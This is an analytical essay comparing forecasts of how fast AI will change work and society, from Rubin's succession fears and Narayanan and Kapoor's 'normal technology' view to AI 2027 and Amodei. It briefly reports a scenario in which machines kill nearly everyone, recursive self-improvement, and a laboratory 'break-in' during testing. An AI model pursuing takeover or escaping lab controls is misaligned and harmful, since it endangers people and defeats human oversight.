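Rubin considered two hopes that the break with the present might be less severe. The first was that machines might keep some human traits, much as people are said to keep a reptilian part of the brain. But evolution blindly builds new parts onto old ones, whereas these machines would choose what to keep, and the extinctionists had given them little reason to keep us. The second was that the machines might be kinder than we are. Kurzweil, however, expected them to devote roughly half their computing power to security, which suggests a world with many enemies.

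Supporters also said that evolution made the succession necessary. Rubin replied that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges a species to commit suicide or to pursue intelligence at the expense of everything else it values. Even if a struggle did come, people would have no reason to surrender before it began. This reply seems right, because a theory of how species disappear doesn't give any of them a reason to cooperate in their own extinction.

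He was less sure whether people could refuse. He wrote that saying no might not be easy, especially if most people came to want what the machines offered. He asked what the offer was worth "so long as saying no (or setting limits) is not impossible", but he didn't prove that this condition holds. He thought it unpromising to try to limit the power of computers, because people already relied on them so heavily and there was no natural place to stop. He wanted people to defend love, courage and other human goods well enough that fewer of them would be tempted. Such a defence may persuade someone not to become software, but it does much less for someone who has to compete with software for a job.

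### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay human and in charge. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) argues that AI will change most of the economy, but over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects, and Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI might be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolutions.

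In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) focus on the long chain of events between an invention and its effects. They write that benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, so each step gives people a chance to shape what happens. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list the steps and what slows each of them.

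| Stage | Example from software | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models improve | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with the agents | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms reorganise, and perhaps each team gets software made for it alone | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

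Adaptation takes longest. When electricity reached factories, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the belts and gears that carried its power around the building. They gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let owners lay out factories around assembly lines and change how they trained and hired workers. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that this stage had not really begun for AI, even in software.

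Reliability is one obstacle. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fail at the other 30. An employer could then give it those 70 tasks and leave it alone. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

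Another obstacle is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly, the engineer would finish in two thirds of the time, so her output would rise by half. Firms can exceed this limit by checking less, as the company that He and colleagues studied seems to have done, but they may have problems later as a result.

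Narayanan also separates four developments that people often expect to arrive together: AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks a laboratory might achieve the first without the others following. Even with more capable AI, a new drug would need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

His position isn't entirely consistent. He says the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI makes the future unlike the past, but he also says that nothing a company does in a laboratory will put us all out of work. If self-improvement could break the pattern, he can't rule out mass unemployment so firmly. The 2025 guide was more cautious, and said in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began improving itself.

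The pair predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is better than professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests, so the prediction has not strictly failed, but it now looks doubtful.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a more basic problem for the view that slow adoption limits the damage, because it happened during a test, before the main model went on sale. Hospitals and banks that are slow to adopt AI can't protect people from harm that starts inside a laboratory.

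### Slow change can still be a break

Narayanan and Kapoor expect working life to change a great deal. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next. In his keynote, Narayanan compared this to moving from rowing a boat to steering a ship.

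The future described in *AI as Normal Technology* looks less reassuring in the longer term. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the view seems to lead, after a few decades, to machines that can replace people in much of what they do, and that "normal" is the wrong word for that outcome. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

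A gradual change can still be a large one. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Few people living through that shift would have noticed an abrupt change in any one year, but most Americans now live in a way their great-grandparents would hardly recognise. Even if Danny Hillis is right that people would get used to merging with robots, the result could still be as strange as Rubin feared.

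Narayanan and Kapoor want to preserve human control, and they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a disaster, however well the AI behaved. In their account, someone who wants no part in AI would still have to adjust, but would have decades to do so. They say that AI won't become a niche most people can ignore. They also point out that companies now release each new ability to everybody at once, so people now have to decide not to use it. In the 1990s, buying a computer and getting online took long enough that most people could put off the decision for years.

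### Accounts of rapid change

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research in 2027, and superintelligence soon follows. In one ending, the machines kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, people slow AI development in time and live in great comfort, while a small committee controls the machines. Opting out would make very little difference in either ending.

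The speed comes from a feedback loop. Suppose the first AI researcher takes twelve months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the last. The next generations take six months, then three, and so on, so ten take just under 24 months. Now suppose each generation also needs three months for work that can't be sped up, such as building hardware or waiting for an experiment. Ten generations then take about 54 months. If each improvement is instead twice as hard to find as the last, every generation takes twelve months and ten take ten years. Much of the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

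In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say he got even the direction of its effects on society wrong. He conceded the second point.

METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that this horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. METR estimated that the best model it had tested by May had a time horizon of 16 hours or more.

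| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 128 hours (about 3 working weeks) | 1,024 hours (about 6 months) |
| 7 months, the rate for 2019–2025 | 52 hours | 172 hours (about 4 weeks) |

These projections start from 16 hours, and METR says its measurements beyond that point are unreliable. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for anyone who depends on the result.

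Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also expects rapid change. In January 2026, he described the coming years as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

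Amodei can call the change inevitable and still ask for a slower pace, since people might be able to delay something they can't prevent. A delay would give institutions time to prepare, but it would not let anyone opt out. He also benefits if people believe his products are extraordinarily powerful, though a slower pace would presumably cost his company money.

Amodei and Narayanan both start from the fact that institutions are slow. Narayanan finds this fairly reassuring, because a slow hospital also delays the harm that a bad AI system could do there. Amodei worries that a slow legislature will not respond in time. Both are partly right, because a slow institution delays harm only if the harm has to pass through it to reach people.

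### Observations that could tell the accounts apart

Both accounts predict rapid progress in laboratories, so seeing it doesn't help us choose between them. They differ over how quickly that progress changes the rest of the economy.

In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Change was much faster inside Anthropic. The company said in September that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

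New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In the simplest version, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in each period. On that assumption, half of American firms would be using AI in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. By the same calculation, Claude would be leading 90% of Anthropic's research within six months. Each curve is drawn through only two points, so neither projection is reliable, but the contrast fits Narayanan's distinction between invention and diffusion fairly well.

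Neither number measures quite the right thing. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a firm that uses AI once a month to tidy up a letter counts the same as one that has handed its accounts over to AI. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting hours regularly would be more useful than counting firms.

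Employment data show a small effect in one group of workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap could be an early sign of general displacement or stay confined to beginners. It matters in either case, because people who never get a first job don't become the experienced workers who can manage without AI.

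Experts as a group expect slower change than Amodei does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outdo very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

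| Observation | Latest value | What would favour rapid change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American firms using AI | 22% | Most firms within about two years, with AI doing a large share of the hours |
| Anthropic's research led by Claude | 26% | Outside evaluators confirm the share, and models improve faster as it rises |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | 19% below peers | The gap spreads to experienced workers |
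| Median expert date for AGI | 2050 | The date keeps moving earlier |

Economic growth would be the clearest sign of a very different future, though a late one. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who notes that income per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century. At 20% a year, it would grow about sixfold in a decade, compared with some 90 years at the twentieth-century rate. An economy growing at 3% would be doing well but would still be recognisably like today's.

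### Errors in judging forecasts

Forecasters who look at one technology alone can misjudge its effects even when they predict the technology correctly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, their number has risen by 55%, according to Prospect. When scans become cheaper and faster to read, doctors order more of them. Kurzweil made a similar mistake when he forecast that by 2019 people would prefer virtual sex because it was safer and more enjoyable.

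People can just as easily err by assuming that what hasn't changed yet never will. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, noted in January that this had not happened. But Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its own products and systems. This is one company's account of itself and covers much less than all software, but anyone who had dismissed the forecast in January would have had to reconsider by the summer.

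Narayanan is open to the same criticism. His June 2026 essay with Kapoor is titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, and the prediction in that title needs more support than the observation. In his keynote, he used cash machines as an example of automation that creates jobs, because they made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. That was true for about three decades, but the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third since the late 2000s, as customers moved to banking online.

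A forecast can depend on which precedent is chosen. Krugman points out that commentators on AI lean heavily on electrification, which brought large gains after a long delay. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. Horses are another precedent. They remained in demand for most of the age of steam because railways needed them to carry goods to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept rising until the 1910s, when it reached about 26 million, and then fell to about 3 million by 1960.
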